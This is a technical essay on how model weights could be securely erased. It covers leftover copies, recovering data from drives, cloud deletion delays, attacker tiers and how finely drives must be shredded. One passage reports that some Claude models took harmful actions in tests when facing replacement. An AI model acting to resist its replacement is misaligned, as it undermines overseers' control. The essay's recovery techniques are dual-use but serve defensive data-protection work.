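Researchers and data-recovery companies regularly buy used drives to see what previous owners left behind. TechRadar's *Millions of deleted files recovered in hard drives purchased online* covers 100 hard drives examined by the company Secure Data Recovery. The company recovered data from 35 drives, or 51% of the 69 that worked and were not encrypted. It found that the other 34 had been sanitised. Of the remaining drives, one was encrypted and 30 were damaged, and the company did not attempt to recover data from the damaged ones. The company sells recovery services, so it benefits from alarming results. Its own account of such purchases, *Hidden Danger of Unsanitized Hard Drives*, covers 114 drives that were listed as sanitised and cost less than $10 each on average.

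A quick look at a drive is a poor way to check that it has been erased. Researchers at Abertay University bought 100 used storage devices, 98 of which appeared to be empty, according to TechRadar's *Here's why you should never sell used USB drives or SSDs*. Only 32 had been properly wiped. The researchers recovered some files from 26 devices and every file from the other 42, so at least 66 of the devices that looked empty still held recoverable files.

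A certificate can also fail to track the chips inside a drive. In *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence*, Schneider, Fukami and colleagues (2025) examined USB flash drives sold as new. They recovered meaningful data from 76 of 1,211 cheap drives, about 6%, because manufacturers had built them with recycled flash chips. They found no sign of recycled chips in 435 expensive drives. If a contractor dismantles a server drive and sells its chips, the serial number on the certificate can no longer be used to trace the data. A destruction contract should therefore forbid the contractor from salvaging memory chips.

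Some people who buy used storage don't look for leftover data. Salehzadeh Niksirat, Korka and colleagues surveyed 46 people who had bought used storage in Switzerland (*Security and Privacy with Second-Hand Storage Devices*, 2024). About 70% had formatted their devices, nearly a third had not checked for data, and none reported using forensic tools. The survey is small and covers ordinary buyers, and someone who bought an AI company's retired drives hoping to find a model would behave very differently.

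These studies mostly cover personal and business data on consumer devices, so their percentages can't be used to predict how often weights survive in a well-run data centre. But they do show that a seller's assurance is weak evidence of erasure, and that drives with readable data are sold in ordinary markets without anyone noticing.

### Drives that accept no commands

A failed drive can't report a status or return blocks for a tester to read, so the owner loses most of the evidence normally used to check an erasure. Chandramouli and Hibbard say destruction may be the only option for such a drive. The exception is a drive whose encryption depended on an outside key that the owner can still destroy.

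A disk failure does not erase the data. A broken circuit board or motor stops the owner from reading a disk, but a laboratory can replace the part. TechRadar reports that many of the damaged or encrypted drives that Secure Data Recovery set aside would have been salvageable. The company left damaged drives alone because of the time and the cost of donor parts. That is sensible for a ten-dollar drive with unknown contents, but the time and cost would not deter somebody who expected to find a model that cost millions to train. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues review earlier work by a research group that repaired "unusable" second-hand disks and examined disks from corporate servers. The group found recoverable data on around 60% of the devices.

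Some drives fail only partly and are easy to misjudge. A worn flash drive may switch to a read-only state, which leaves all the weights readable but prevents anyone from overwriting them. Another drive may die during an erasure. If an overwrite of a 1 TB file stops after 400 GB, at least 600 GB remains. An owner should treat any drive that fails during sanitisation as unsanitised, even if the log shows no error before the failure.

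For a failed drive, the useful evidence is physical. The drive may not be able to report its serial number electronically, so the technician who removes it should copy the agreed number from the label, then lock the drive away until it is destroyed. A second person should match the number just before the drive enters the shredder or furnace, then inspect what comes out. The certificate should record that no logical technique was possible and why.

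Failed drives also tend to disappear from inventories. Many companies count drives with software that queries each server, and these queries don't detect dead drives. When a technician replaces one, the software lists the new drive and the total stays the same, while the old drive sits in a drawer with a copy of the model. Repair tickets and purchase records still show that the old drive existed, so the owner should compare the certificates with those records as well as with the software's list.

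## How are the remaining copies found?

Finding every copy is the hardest step in erasing model weights, but Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation already knows where its information is. That assumption is fair for a payroll database, which is kept in one official location and which few people need to copy. But engineers copy a model whenever they compress it, test it, train it further or move it closer to its users, and the new file often has a different name, size and format.

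NIST's separate draft guide, *Data Classification Practices* (2026), demonstrates how to discover, identify and label sensitive "unstructured" data, which roughly means files outside a database. Weight files are unstructured data, but tools of this kind usually search for recognisable content, such as social security numbers, and a weight file contains nothing human-readable apart from its header. A developer therefore needs its own list of places to search, and the simplest way to make one is to follow the model from training to retirement.

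### Copies along a model's life

Training leaves the first copies. A long run can crash, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint from which it can resume. When the run ends, engineers convert the finished model to the format that their serving software reads, and often make a smaller version with fewer bits per parameter. They may also fine-tune the model, training it a little more for a particular task. Some fine-tuning methods produce only an adapter, a small file of adjustments used with the original weights. Merging the adapter into the original weights produces another full set of weights.

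| Copy | Can it run as a model? |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Yes, though an early one is less capable |
| Replica in another region | Yes |
| Version in another format | Yes |
| Lower-precision version | Yes, usually with a small loss of quality |
| Merged fine-tune | Yes, with altered behaviour |
| Adapter | Only together with the original weights |
| Cache on a serving machine | Yes, or one piece if each machine loads only its share |
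| Container image (a program packaged with everything it needs) | Yes, if somebody packed the weights inside |
| Crash dump (memory saved when a program fails) | Usually only a part |
| Snapshot of a disk | Yes, if the file was on the disk at that moment |
| Old version in object storage | Yes |
| Full backup | Yes |
| Incremental backup, which stores only recent changes | Perhaps only together with earlier backups |
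| Copy at a cloud host, evaluator or customer | Yes |

Partial copies matter because a thief may be able to rebuild the full model from them. If a model runs on eight accelerators and a fault stops all eight processes, each process may write a crash dump, and the eight dumps together could contain every parameter. An adapter is useless without its base model, but if anyone can download the base model, a thief who has the adapter can reconstruct the whole fine-tuned model.

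The usefulness of a single fragment depends on how the owner split the file. A model consists of layers that process the input one after another. Some servers give each accelerator a slice of every layer, and a single slice is of little use. Others give each accelerator several complete layers. In 2024, Andrey Gromov and colleagues found that they could remove up to about half the layers of some open models, with a little retraining, before scores on question-answering tests collapsed. A thief can't choose which layers are missing, as the researchers did, but a copy that lacks a few layers may still be repairable.

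### A count for a one-trillion-parameter model

The count of 201 copies in the earlier example left out everything that happened before and around serving. The largest files come from training, because a checkpoint usually contains more than the weights. Many developers train with Adam, a method that keeps two running averages for every parameter and uses them to decide the next adjustment. If the weights and both averages take four bytes each, then

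4 + 4 + 4 = 12 bytes per parameter

12 bytes × 10¹² parameters = 12 TB per checkpoint

Anyone who only wants to run the model can throw away the 8 TB of averages and keep the 4 TB of weights. Suppose the company kept 20 checkpoints and made a modest number of other copies:

| Stage | What the company has | Copies | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Checkpoints, 12 TB each | 20 | 240 TB |
| Training | Finished model at two bytes per parameter, in two regions | 2 | 4 TB |
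| Serving | Master object at one byte per parameter | 1 | 1 TB |
| Serving | Local drives of 100 servers | 100 | 100 TB |
| Serving | Accelerator memory in the same servers | 100 | 100 TB |
| Serving | Half-byte version | 1 | 0.5 TB |
| Serving | Merged fine-tunes | 5 | 5 TB |
| Outside companies | One evaluator and two cloud partners | 3 | 3 TB |
| Backup | Six monthly backups, each with the two-byte and one-byte files | 12 | 18 TB |
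| Backup | One archived checkpoint | 1 | 12 TB |
| **Total** | | **245** | **483.5 TB** |

The count is conservative because it excludes host memory, crash dumps, snapshots and the redundant copies that an object storage service keeps.

Suppose the company erases everything except one forgotten monthly backup. It has erased 243 of 245 copies and 99.4% of the bytes, but the remaining 3 TB fits on one ordinary drive and contains two full copies of the finished model. A statement that the company had deleted the model would be false, even if every certificate behind it were accurate.

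A small chance of missing each copy adds up quickly. If the company had a 99% chance of finding and erasing each copy, independently of the others, its chance of getting them all would be

0.99²⁴⁵ ≈ 8.5%

That is too pessimistic, because the copies aren't independent. One list of servers covers 200 of them. If the company had a 99% chance of remembering each of the ten rows in the table, and never missed a copy within a row, its chance of finding every copy would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The true figure is probably between the two. Most of the copies are in the serving fleet, but people forget the rows with only one or two files.

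### Searching for files

The usual way to search for a known file is by its hash, a short value computed from the file's contents. Identical files always have identical hashes, whatever their names. The company can hash its known weight files and every other file it stores, then look for matches. A machine that reads 2 GB per second would need about 290 days to read 50 petabytes (50,000 TB), but a hundred machines could finish in three days.

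A hash search finds only exact copies, because changing a single bit gives a completely different hash. Routine engineering changes much more than that. A copy that stores each weight in half a byte won't match one that uses a full byte, and even identical weights won't match if somebody has split them into pieces of a different size or edited the model's name in the header. The company can instead hash each layer's weights separately, without the header. Those hashes still match after renaming or regrouping, but not after a change of precision.

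Searching file headers takes less work and also catches many converted copies. A header typically lists the name and dimensions of each block of numbers, and those dimensions usually stay the same when the weights are converted to lower precision. A scanner needs to read only the start of each file, but it will miss weights inside an encrypted archive, a disk image or a crash dump, where the header may be hidden or absent.

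### Fingerprints

To decide whether a suspicious file derives from the model, an examiner can compare the numbers themselves. Correlation is a measure that equals 1 when two lists rise and fall exactly together, and is close to 0 when they are unrelated. For *n* pairs of unrelated numbers, chance typically produces a correlation of about 1/√*n*. With a million parameters from matching positions, that is

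1 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.001

Rounding bell-shaped weights sensibly to the 16 values that half a byte can represent leaves a correlation of around 0.99 with the original, so a sample of a million parameters would be enough to identify a copy. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a fine-tuned copy should also be easy to identify. Someone who wants to hide a copy can reorder the units within each layer, which moves the weights to different positions without changing the model's answers. The examiner would then have to match up the units before comparing the weights.

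This test requires the suspect file. If another company runs the suspect model on its own servers, the owner can only send the model questions and study its answers. Some fingerprinting methods train a model to give an odd reply to a secret question so the owner can recognise it later. Further training may make the model less likely to give that reply, and the company running it may filter the reply out. The owner can't question a copy on an unplugged drive, so this method can expose a thief who sells access to the model but not one who only stores it.

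### Access logs and lineage records

An access log records who read a file and when, which can lead the company to copies it didn't know about. Suppose each of the hundred servers downloaded the 1 TB master object once in a month, but the log shows 130 TB of downloads. The extra 30 TB could be 30 more copies or failed downloads and restarts, and the account names in the log should help to tell which.

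A log can help find copies only if logging began before they were made. On Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, the main logging service records reads of individual objects only if the customer turns that option on. AWS also warns that if the log is stored in the same account, that storage disappears when the account closes. A company that closed an account to get rid of a model could therefore destroy its best evidence of where else the model was copied.

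A log also doesn't show what happens to a file after its first download. A lineage record tracks the files derived from it, listing each one's parent, the program that made it, its location and the person responsible. To erase a model, the company can start at the original and trace its converted versions, fine-tunes and backups. Programs can write these entries automatically whenever they save a model, but they won't record copies that engineers make by hand. *CM-12*, security vendor UpGuard's summary of NIST's control on information location, lists similar gaps: copies in unmonitored development environments, retired machines no longer in the inventory, and undocumented transfers between systems. Asking the engineers who worked on the model may turn up more of these copies than any scanner.

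Running two different searches gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. Outside its serving machines, the example company has 45 copies. Suppose a scan of file headers finds 36 of them, the lineage record lists 30, and 24 appear in both. The estimated total is

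36 × 30 ÷ 24 = 45

The two searches found 36 and 30 copies, with 24 found by both, which gives an estimated total of 36 × 30 / 24 = 45. Together they found 36 + 30 − 24 = 42 different copies, so about three are missing. The method assumes that finding a copy in one search doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. Both searches could miss an offline drive that somebody filled by hand, and the estimate would then be too low. The method is still useful as a warning, because very little overlap between the searches suggests that many more copies remain.

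### Old versions and locked backups

Deleting a copy found in cloud storage doesn't always remove it. Many companies turn on versioning, which keeps earlier versions of an object when somebody overwrites or deletes it. AWS's *Managing delete markers* explains that a simple delete request in such a bucket (a named container for objects) "doesn't remove any data from the bucket". It leaves every version in place and adds a marker that makes the object look deleted. To remove the data, the owner has to name the version in the request.

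Some backups block deletion. Ransomware attackers often try to destroy a company's backups, so companies store backups that nobody can alter for a fixed time. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two kinds of lock. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can still delete the object. In compliance mode, nobody can delete it or shorten the lock period, including the account's most powerful user. A request to delete a specific locked version fails with an error, but a simple delete request returns the success code "200 OK" while only adding a marker and leaving the data in place. A script that checks for that code could therefore report a locked 1 TB model as deleted. Automatic clean-up rules don't remove locked old versions either.

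The lock can also apply by default to everything in a bucket. If a nightly job copies the weights into a bucket with a one-year compliance lock on 1 March 2026, the company can't delete that copy before 1 March 2027, even if a partner's contract or a court order requires it. The only way AWS offers to delete it sooner is to delete the whole account, along with everything else in it. This also takes time, because the owner can reopen a closed account for 90 days. If the company encrypted the backup with its own key, it can instead destroy the key and leave the ciphertext in place until the lock expires.

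Locked backups are a sensible defence for most business data, and they can protect a developer from losing its only copy of a model. But the developer should decide in advance which models need a locked backup and for how long, so that weights don't enter one by accident.

### Deletion periods at cloud providers

Cloud providers delay deleting stored data, as they do with master keys, and data takes longer to expire from backups than from working storage.

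| Provider and event | Documented period |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud Storage, object deleted | Recoverable for 7 days by default; customers can choose 7 to 90 days or turn this off |
| Google Cloud, deletion request | Recovery period of up to 30 days; generally about two months to leave active systems; at most about 180 days including backups |
| Microsoft, subscription ends | 90 days of retention, then deletion within another 90 days, including cached and backup copies |
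| AWS, account closed | The owner can reopen the account for 90 days; AWS then deletes its content |

Customers cannot permanently delete single objects during the recovery period for those objects. Google Cloud explains that the deleted objects are hidden and that one command restores them. A thief with the right permissions could presumably run that command too. A Google Cloud document last updated in May 2024 describes the longer process for deletion requests. After the recovery period, most services mark the space as free and overwrite it over time. Google's backups are large snapshots of whole systems, so one customer's file normally stays until the snapshot expires. In Cloud Storage, Google also destroys the encryption keys, which can make the data unreadable well before it overwrites the data.

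Microsoft's two periods also add up to 180 days, though the second applies only to the services listed in its terms. If a company deletes a model from Google's service on 1 March, or lets a Microsoft subscription expire that day, a backup could remain until 28 August. A partner that promises to erase its copy "within 30 days" may therefore be promising something its cloud provider hasn't agreed to do. The providers also set these limits themselves, and a customer can't observe when the data are actually erased.

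The 180-day period starts only for data the customer deletes. Snapshots and backups the customer made are separate items, and deleting the original usually leaves them in place. In the example, the company would have to find and delete all six monthly backups, and the 180 days would start again with each request.

### Reasons to keep a copy

Some copies are kept on purpose. A company that expects a lawsuit may have to preserve evidence under a legal hold, and that evidence may include the weights. If a model gave harmful advice, an investigator would want to test the same version, since a later one may answer differently. Auditors and scientists who need to reproduce a result also need the same version.

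In AWS storage, a legal hold has no expiry date and stays until somebody with permission removes it. People may forget to remove it when a case ends, so the copy may be kept after it is no longer needed. An inventory should therefore list an owner and a review date for each hold. While the hold lasts, the company can still reduce its exposure by keeping one encrypted copy offline and erasing the rest.

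Developers may also want to keep their models for good. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It said that some users value a particular model, that researchers can still learn from old ones, and that some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The reason it called most speculative was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

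A "retired" model at Anthropic is therefore one that customers can no longer use as before, but whose weights still exist. Storing the weights is cheap, since a 2 TB file costs about $480 a year at a typical price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Protecting them is harder, because the company has to guard the file for as long as it stays in business, and weights that may earn nothing may still be valuable to a thief. Supporters of preservation can fairly answer that erasure is irreversible and that a developer can retire a model, keep its weights and still get rid of most copies. In the example of 245 copies, switching off the servers clears the 100 in accelerator memory, and erasing the servers' local drives removes another 100. The pledge covers a model's weights rather than every copy of them, so a developer could honor it and still erase old checkpoints and cached files.

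### Copies beyond recall

Once the weights are public, searching the owner's systems won't find the copies other people hold. In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan. BitTorrent lets everyone who downloads a file pass it on to others. The four models had about 117 billion parameters in total, or roughly 235 GB at two bytes each. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it couldn't send requests to people it didn't know. Within days, programmers were converting the weights to four-bit files that ran on laptops. These files had new hashes, so a search for the original hashes would miss them.

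Customers' copies can leak in the same way. In January 2024 a model called miqu-1-70b appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an older Mistral model. A watermark can help an owner recognise a leaked model and, if every customer gets a different one, show whose copy leaked, but it can't bring the copy back.

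Reports of a more recent case conflict. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the company said in its bulletin on the first intrusion that it had found no evidence that anyone had reached models or training data. Fireworks published a fuller statement on 9 November. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the intruders accessed datasets and "other AI-related data". Inc. Russia lists model weights among the compromised data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, mentions "partially created" models and links them to the first intrusion.

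Some weights were probably exposed, but these accounts don't establish whose they were or whether any set was complete. Fireworks mainly serves open models, which anyone can download, so the most sensitive weights on its systems would probably be its customers' own fine-tunes. The second intrusion is an example of how far copies travel. It began at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's development machines, and the customers may have had no contract with that provider.

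Deleting data after a theft doesn't affect anything the intruders have already taken. Greig reports that the software company Notion, a Fireworks customer, learned of the incident on 2 November, disconnected its systems and deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks. The intruders had reached the development machines nine days earlier, on 24 October. Deletion was still worthwhile because it protected against another intrusion.

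Many incidents described as theft from AI companies don't involve weights. The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 AI platforms that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026. In several of them, Infobae reports, the intruders wanted access keys to run models at the victims' expense. Intruders used one stolen key to make about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. The owner can end a thief's access to the model by cancelling the key.

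Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, is harder to undo. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* covers Anthropic's accusation in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. A model trained this way may imitate some of the original's abilities, but its weights are different. Neither a hash nor a comparison of parameters would match it to the original, and an order to erase every copy of the original weights wouldn't cover it unless it also mentioned models trained on the original's output.

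## How much attacker effort should be assumed, and which method follows?

How thoroughly an owner should erase a copy of the weights depends on who might try to recover it. Chandramouli and Hibbard judge sanitisation against a given level of effort, so a drive can be safe from one attacker but not from another who puts in more effort.

An owner can't decide how thorough erasure must be without specifying which attacker to defend against. Some attack is conceivable against almost every method, so a cautious engineer could reject them all, while a hurried one could accept a quick format. To specify the attacker, an organisation estimates the people, time and money the attacker would have, which it can do before examining any particular drive.

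### RAND's five tiers of attacker

A widely used scale of attacker effort comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which examined how thieves might steal the most advanced models. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts and then sorted attacks into five tiers, called operational capacities and numbered OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also a RAND report, reused the tiers in examining how to protect the techniques behind AI models.

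| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Who this includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
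| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Each budget covers a single operation, and the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The budget also leaves out what the attacker already owns. RAND warns that the full cost of developing an attack overstates what a state pays to use it, because states build tools once and use them many times. The same should be true of data recovery. An agency that already has a laboratory for reading damaged chips pays mainly for staff time on the next drive, so an owner can't assume that the cost of a laboratory would deter an attack on a single drive.

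In the three lower tiers, RAND's outside attackers start with no access to the organisation and have to break in. Somebody who buys a discarded drive skips most of that work. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the routes to theft, and warns that such a copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. If a company defends its servers against OC4 and its old drives against OC2, an OC4 attacker will target the drives. An owner should therefore assume at least as strong an attacker for a discarded drive as for the server it came from.

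RAND doesn't prescribe a tier for any particular model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise describe what each level of protection would require and leave the choice to the organisation. RAND's experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed about the strongest. Some thought the measures meant for OC3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

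### Where recovery attempts fall on the scale

Chandramouli and Hibbard describe attacks ranging from those done at a keyboard to those done in a state-of-the-art laboratory. They don't use RAND's tiers, and RAND didn't rate the recovery of erased data, so matching the two scales is a judgement that published attacks can only partly guide.

| Recovery attempt | Evidence of the effort needed | Lowest plausible tier |
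|---|---|---|
| Running recovery software on a drive with deleted files | Researchers recover files from second-hand drives this way | OC1 |
| Reading flash chips directly after an overwrite | Wei and colleagues used a $1,000 reader and thought $200 would be enough | OC2 |
| Repairing a failed disk with parts from another | Recovery companies sell this as a service | OC2 |
| Altering a drive's firmware to get past a password | Two academics did it with a debugging device | OC2 or OC3 |
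| Cooling a running server's memory and reading it | A university team did it with ordinary modules, but the attacker must reach the server | OC3 |
| Reading cells in a broken piece of a modern flash chip | No public demonstration | OC4 or OC5, if anyone |

Most of the attacks in this table cost much less than people might expect of laboratory work. Wei and colleagues built a chip reader that was within even the OC1 budget, though an amateur would struggle with the skills required. Their work dates from 2011, and current drives scramble and often encrypt their data, so reading the chips now takes more expertise and may yield nothing. Relying on the clear method for a flash drive would still be unwise if the attacker could be in OC2 or above.

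Clearing a hard disk protects its data against far stronger attackers, except for the small amount in retired sectors, which firmware tools may be able to reach. An owner that sorts its drives by type can therefore spend less effort on the hard disks.

This comparison fits insiders badly because they don't need to recover anything from an erased drive. RAND groups them with criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, but an engineer can copy the key before a cryptographic erasure or take the drive on its way to the shredder. Having two people handle each drive helps more against insiders than choosing a stronger erase command.

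### The SL5 draft

RAND matched its five tiers of attacker with five security levels, and the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is named after the highest level. In it, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker in the top tier, OC5, with about 1,000 experts and access built up over decades. Their main use case is a company close to fully automating its own AI research, because other states would then have strong reasons to steal its models. The non-profit task force behind the draft wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

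Version 0.1, from March 2026, contains 43 controls in ten families. None belongs to media protection, the family in which NIST's general catalogue puts sanitisation. A copy of the web edition, updated on 4 June 2026, still lists 43 controls in ten families. Media protection is missing because Thiergart and colleagues began with measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip designs. For much of the rest, they intend to build on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline for cloud systems that handle secret information, and on the baselines beneath it. Those baselines already have rules for sanitising media.

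RAND's summary of its levels is similar. It mentions the careful disposal of printed materials at the second level, but leaves the disposal of drives to outside standards. The third level calls for NIST SP 800-171 and the fourth for FedRAMP High, a baseline for sensitive government cloud systems. Both standards require organisations to sanitise media. The fifth level adds a policy of irrecoverable keys, which rules out any alternative way to retrieve them. That policy would make cryptographic erasure much more dependable, because no escrowed copy of a key could survive.

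The closest that Thiergart and colleagues' draft comes to an erasure rule is a requirement about tampering. Accelerators in the most protected areas must detect physical attacks, and their response "may include zeroization of sensitive data", meaning the device wipes itself. That could protect weights in a stolen machine, but wiping is optional and the requirement doesn't cover the planned retirement of a machine. The NIST text quoted in the draft also includes disposal among the stages at which organisations should use anti-tamper techniques, but the draft's own guidance on that control covers only design, manufacturing and integration.

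The omission matters because their design would put more weights on portable drives. Systems that handle the weights sit in "weight enclaves", isolated networks with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Anything too large for that limit must travel between sites on encrypted physical media. The draft suggests, speculatively, that a company could train one model at several sites by exchanging updates this way once a day. One drive in each direction every day would make

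2 × 365 = 730 deliveries a year

and the company would have to wipe or destroy every drive it used.

Some disposal measures also take years to prepare. The owner must buy drives with tested erase commands, encrypt them before the first write, and find room for destruction equipment inside the secure area. A later version of the standard should probably include these measures. The draft's staffing rules would already prevent a contractor who came to shred drives in the most protected areas from being alone with them, since they require two authorised people in those areas at all times and a continuous escort for outside contractors.

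RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach the fifth level, and that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined state. The outlook for erasure is better because an owner can already melt a drive, and even an attacker with a billion dollars can't recover data from the molten metal.

### From attacker to method

NIST's 2014 revision has a decision chart for choosing a method. The choice depends first on the harm that disclosure would cause (low, moderate or high), then on whether anyone will reuse the medium and whether it will leave the organisation's control. For moderate harm, the chart recommends clearing a medium that will be reused under the organisation's control, purging one that will be reused outside it, and destroying one that nobody will reuse. For high harm, it recommends purging a medium that will be reused under the organisation's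 control and destroying any other.

The table below pairs moderate harm with OC1 and OC2, and high harm with the other tiers. This pairing is an inference, because NIST's chart doesn't cover attackers. "N" marks a method that follows from the chart if the pairing is accepted, and "I" marks a further inference.

| Assumed attacker | Reused inside | Returned to the maker | Sold | Scrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
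| OC1 or OC2 | Clear (N), but purge flash (I) | Purge (N) | Purge (N) | Destroy (N) |
| OC3 | Purge (N) | Keep and destroy (N) | Keep and destroy (N) | Destroy (N) |
| OC4 | Purge in two ways, and reuse only under equal protection (I) | Keep and destroy (N) | Keep and destroy (N) | Purge, then destroy (I) |
| OC5 | As for OC4, without leaving the secure area (I) | Keep and destroy (N) | Keep and destroy (N) | Purge, then melt or burn on site (I) |

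"Returned" means exchanged under warranty. A drive sent for repair under a suitable confidentiality contract belongs in the first column. The table covers only drives, because resetting most accelerators and leaving them unplugged for a while is enough to erase them.

An owner who writes a policy from this table should check that policy against IEEE 2883 and its companion, IEEE 2883.1, which SNIA lists as a recommended practice for using the sanitisation methods.

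One feature of NIST's chart looks odd. Purge, by definition, should defeat state-of-the-art laboratory recovery, yet the chart calls for destruction when highly sensitive media leave. If every purge worked, destruction would add nothing. It is there for the purges that fail, and the failure rate matters more as the number of drives grows. Suppose a purge silently fails on one drive in 1,000. Across 100 drives, the chance of at least one failure is

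1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If destruction also fails once in 1,000 times, and the two kinds of failure are independent, the chance that both happen to a given drive is one in a million. The chance that both happen to at least one of the 100 drives is about 0.01%. In practice, the failures may not be independent. For example, a drive that staff lose track of gets neither treatment.

If independent reviews of finished drives show that the L.O.C.K. design works as intended, an owner could reasonably sell drives in the table's OC3 row after a purge. I would still keep the OC4 and OC5 rows as they are, because a resale price of a few hundred dollars doesn't justify relying on a new design to stop an intelligence agency.

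### How much a fragment of flash can hold

Destroying a drive usually means breaking it into pieces, so the owner has to decide how small the pieces must be. The National Security Agency's manual for devices that held classified data, Policy Manual 9-12, has long called for particles about 2 mm across for solid-state drives. Recent flash chips store very roughly 20 to 30 Gbit on each square millimetre. At 25 Gbit, a piece 2 mm by 2 mm from one chip could hold

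2 × 2 × 25 = 100 Gbit = 12.5 GB

This is enough for 12.5 billion one-byte parameters, which is 1.25% of the 1 TB model or the whole of a small model. Around 2013, when chips stored about 1 Gbit per square millimetre, a piece of the same size would have held 0.5 GB. At today's density, chips would have to be ground into a fine powder, with pieces about 0.018 mm across, for each piece to hold only 1 MB. This explains why NIST is cautious about shredding, and why melting or burning is better for valuable weights.

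A fragment that contains data is still a long way from data that somebody can read. A flash chip needs its control circuits and wiring to read its cells, and breaking the chip cuts them. A laboratory would have to probe the cells one by one, through hundreds of stacked layers. Researchers have read flash with electron microscopes, but on older chips with much larger cells in a single layer. Suppose an instrument could read 1,000 bits per second from a broken piece. For one fragment it would take

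10¹¹ bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 10⁸ seconds ≈ 3.2 years

and the attacker would need at least 80 fragments for the whole model. The drive also scrambles its data and spreads each file over many chips, so the attacker would then have to put the pieces in order.

Pieces that are too large are a more realistic danger. A one-terabit chip at this density measures about 40 square millimetres, and manufacturers stack up to 16 of them in a package smaller than a postage stamp. Such a package holds

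16 × 125 GB = 2 TB

which is enough for two copies of the 1 TB model. Many industrial shredders produce strips 20 mm wide or more, so a whole package can pass between the blades. Somebody who finds it in the debris can attach it to a chip reader and avoid microscopes altogether. The cost of this attack is closer to OC2 than OC5.

The size of the pieces matters much less after a sound cryptographic erasure, because the fragments then contain only ciphertext. An owner should therefore purge a working drive before shredding it, which also protects the drive on its way to the shredder. Small pieces matter most for failed drives that the owner couldn't purge, because their keys may still be in the debris.

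### What part of a model is worth having

The value of a partial model doesn't rise in proportion to its size. The file header may be a few kilobytes, but it lists the model's layers and their dimensions. RAND notes that a thief might infer a model's architecture from the structure of its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the innovations used to make them. A competitor could find this information useful without running the model. The drive may also hold training code, and a 12.5 GB fragment could hold a large company's entire AI codebase.

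If an attacker recovers more than the header but less than the full model, the value of the recovered data depends on which parts survive. One percent of the parameters, scattered at random, is almost useless for running the model. But many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each piece of input through only a few of many parallel blocks. Such a model may still work with some blocks missing, though less well. No published experiment seems to have rebuilt a large model from the remains of erased drives, so any threshold is a guess. If an attacker could assemble half of a model, it is prudent to treat the whole model as exposed.

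With model weights, remnants from different drives can add up. An office's old laptops hold different documents, so a little data left on each remains a little data. A hundred servers running the same model hold a hundred identical copies. If each drive keeps a random share *r* of the model after erasure, and an attacker obtains *n* drives, the attacker can expect to recover

coverage = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

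| Share left on each drive | 1 drive | 10 drives | 100 drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 12.4% | 12.4% | 73% | Over 99.99% |

The last row is the worst case from the earlier example, where an overwritten drive could keep up to 124 GB of the 1 TB model in its spare area. One such drive is of little use to a thief, but a pallet of a hundred could contain nearly the whole model. The formula assumes that each drive keeps a different random part. Servers that run the same software may leave similar parts, which would lower the coverage. The thief would also need to know where each recovered page belongs.

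The same arithmetic applies to shredded drives. Mixing the debris of many drives normally makes recovery harder, because an attacker can't tell whose data a fragment holds. But if a hundred drives all held the same model, the attacker has a hundred chances to find each part. An owner should therefore limit how much data may remain across all the drives combined, and avoid selling all the drives that held one model to the same buyer.

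### What destruction costs

For the owner of valuable weights, the lost hardware is usually a small expense. Suppose a used 8 TB server drive would sell for $300. Destroying the hundred drives in the example would lose

100 × $300 = $30,000

RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The drives would be worth 0.04% of that. But a cloud provider that destroyed all of its million drives would lose $300 million in resale value, mostly to protect data that no skilled attacker wants. The provider can avoid much of this loss by keeping valuable weights on a marked set of drives and destroying only those.

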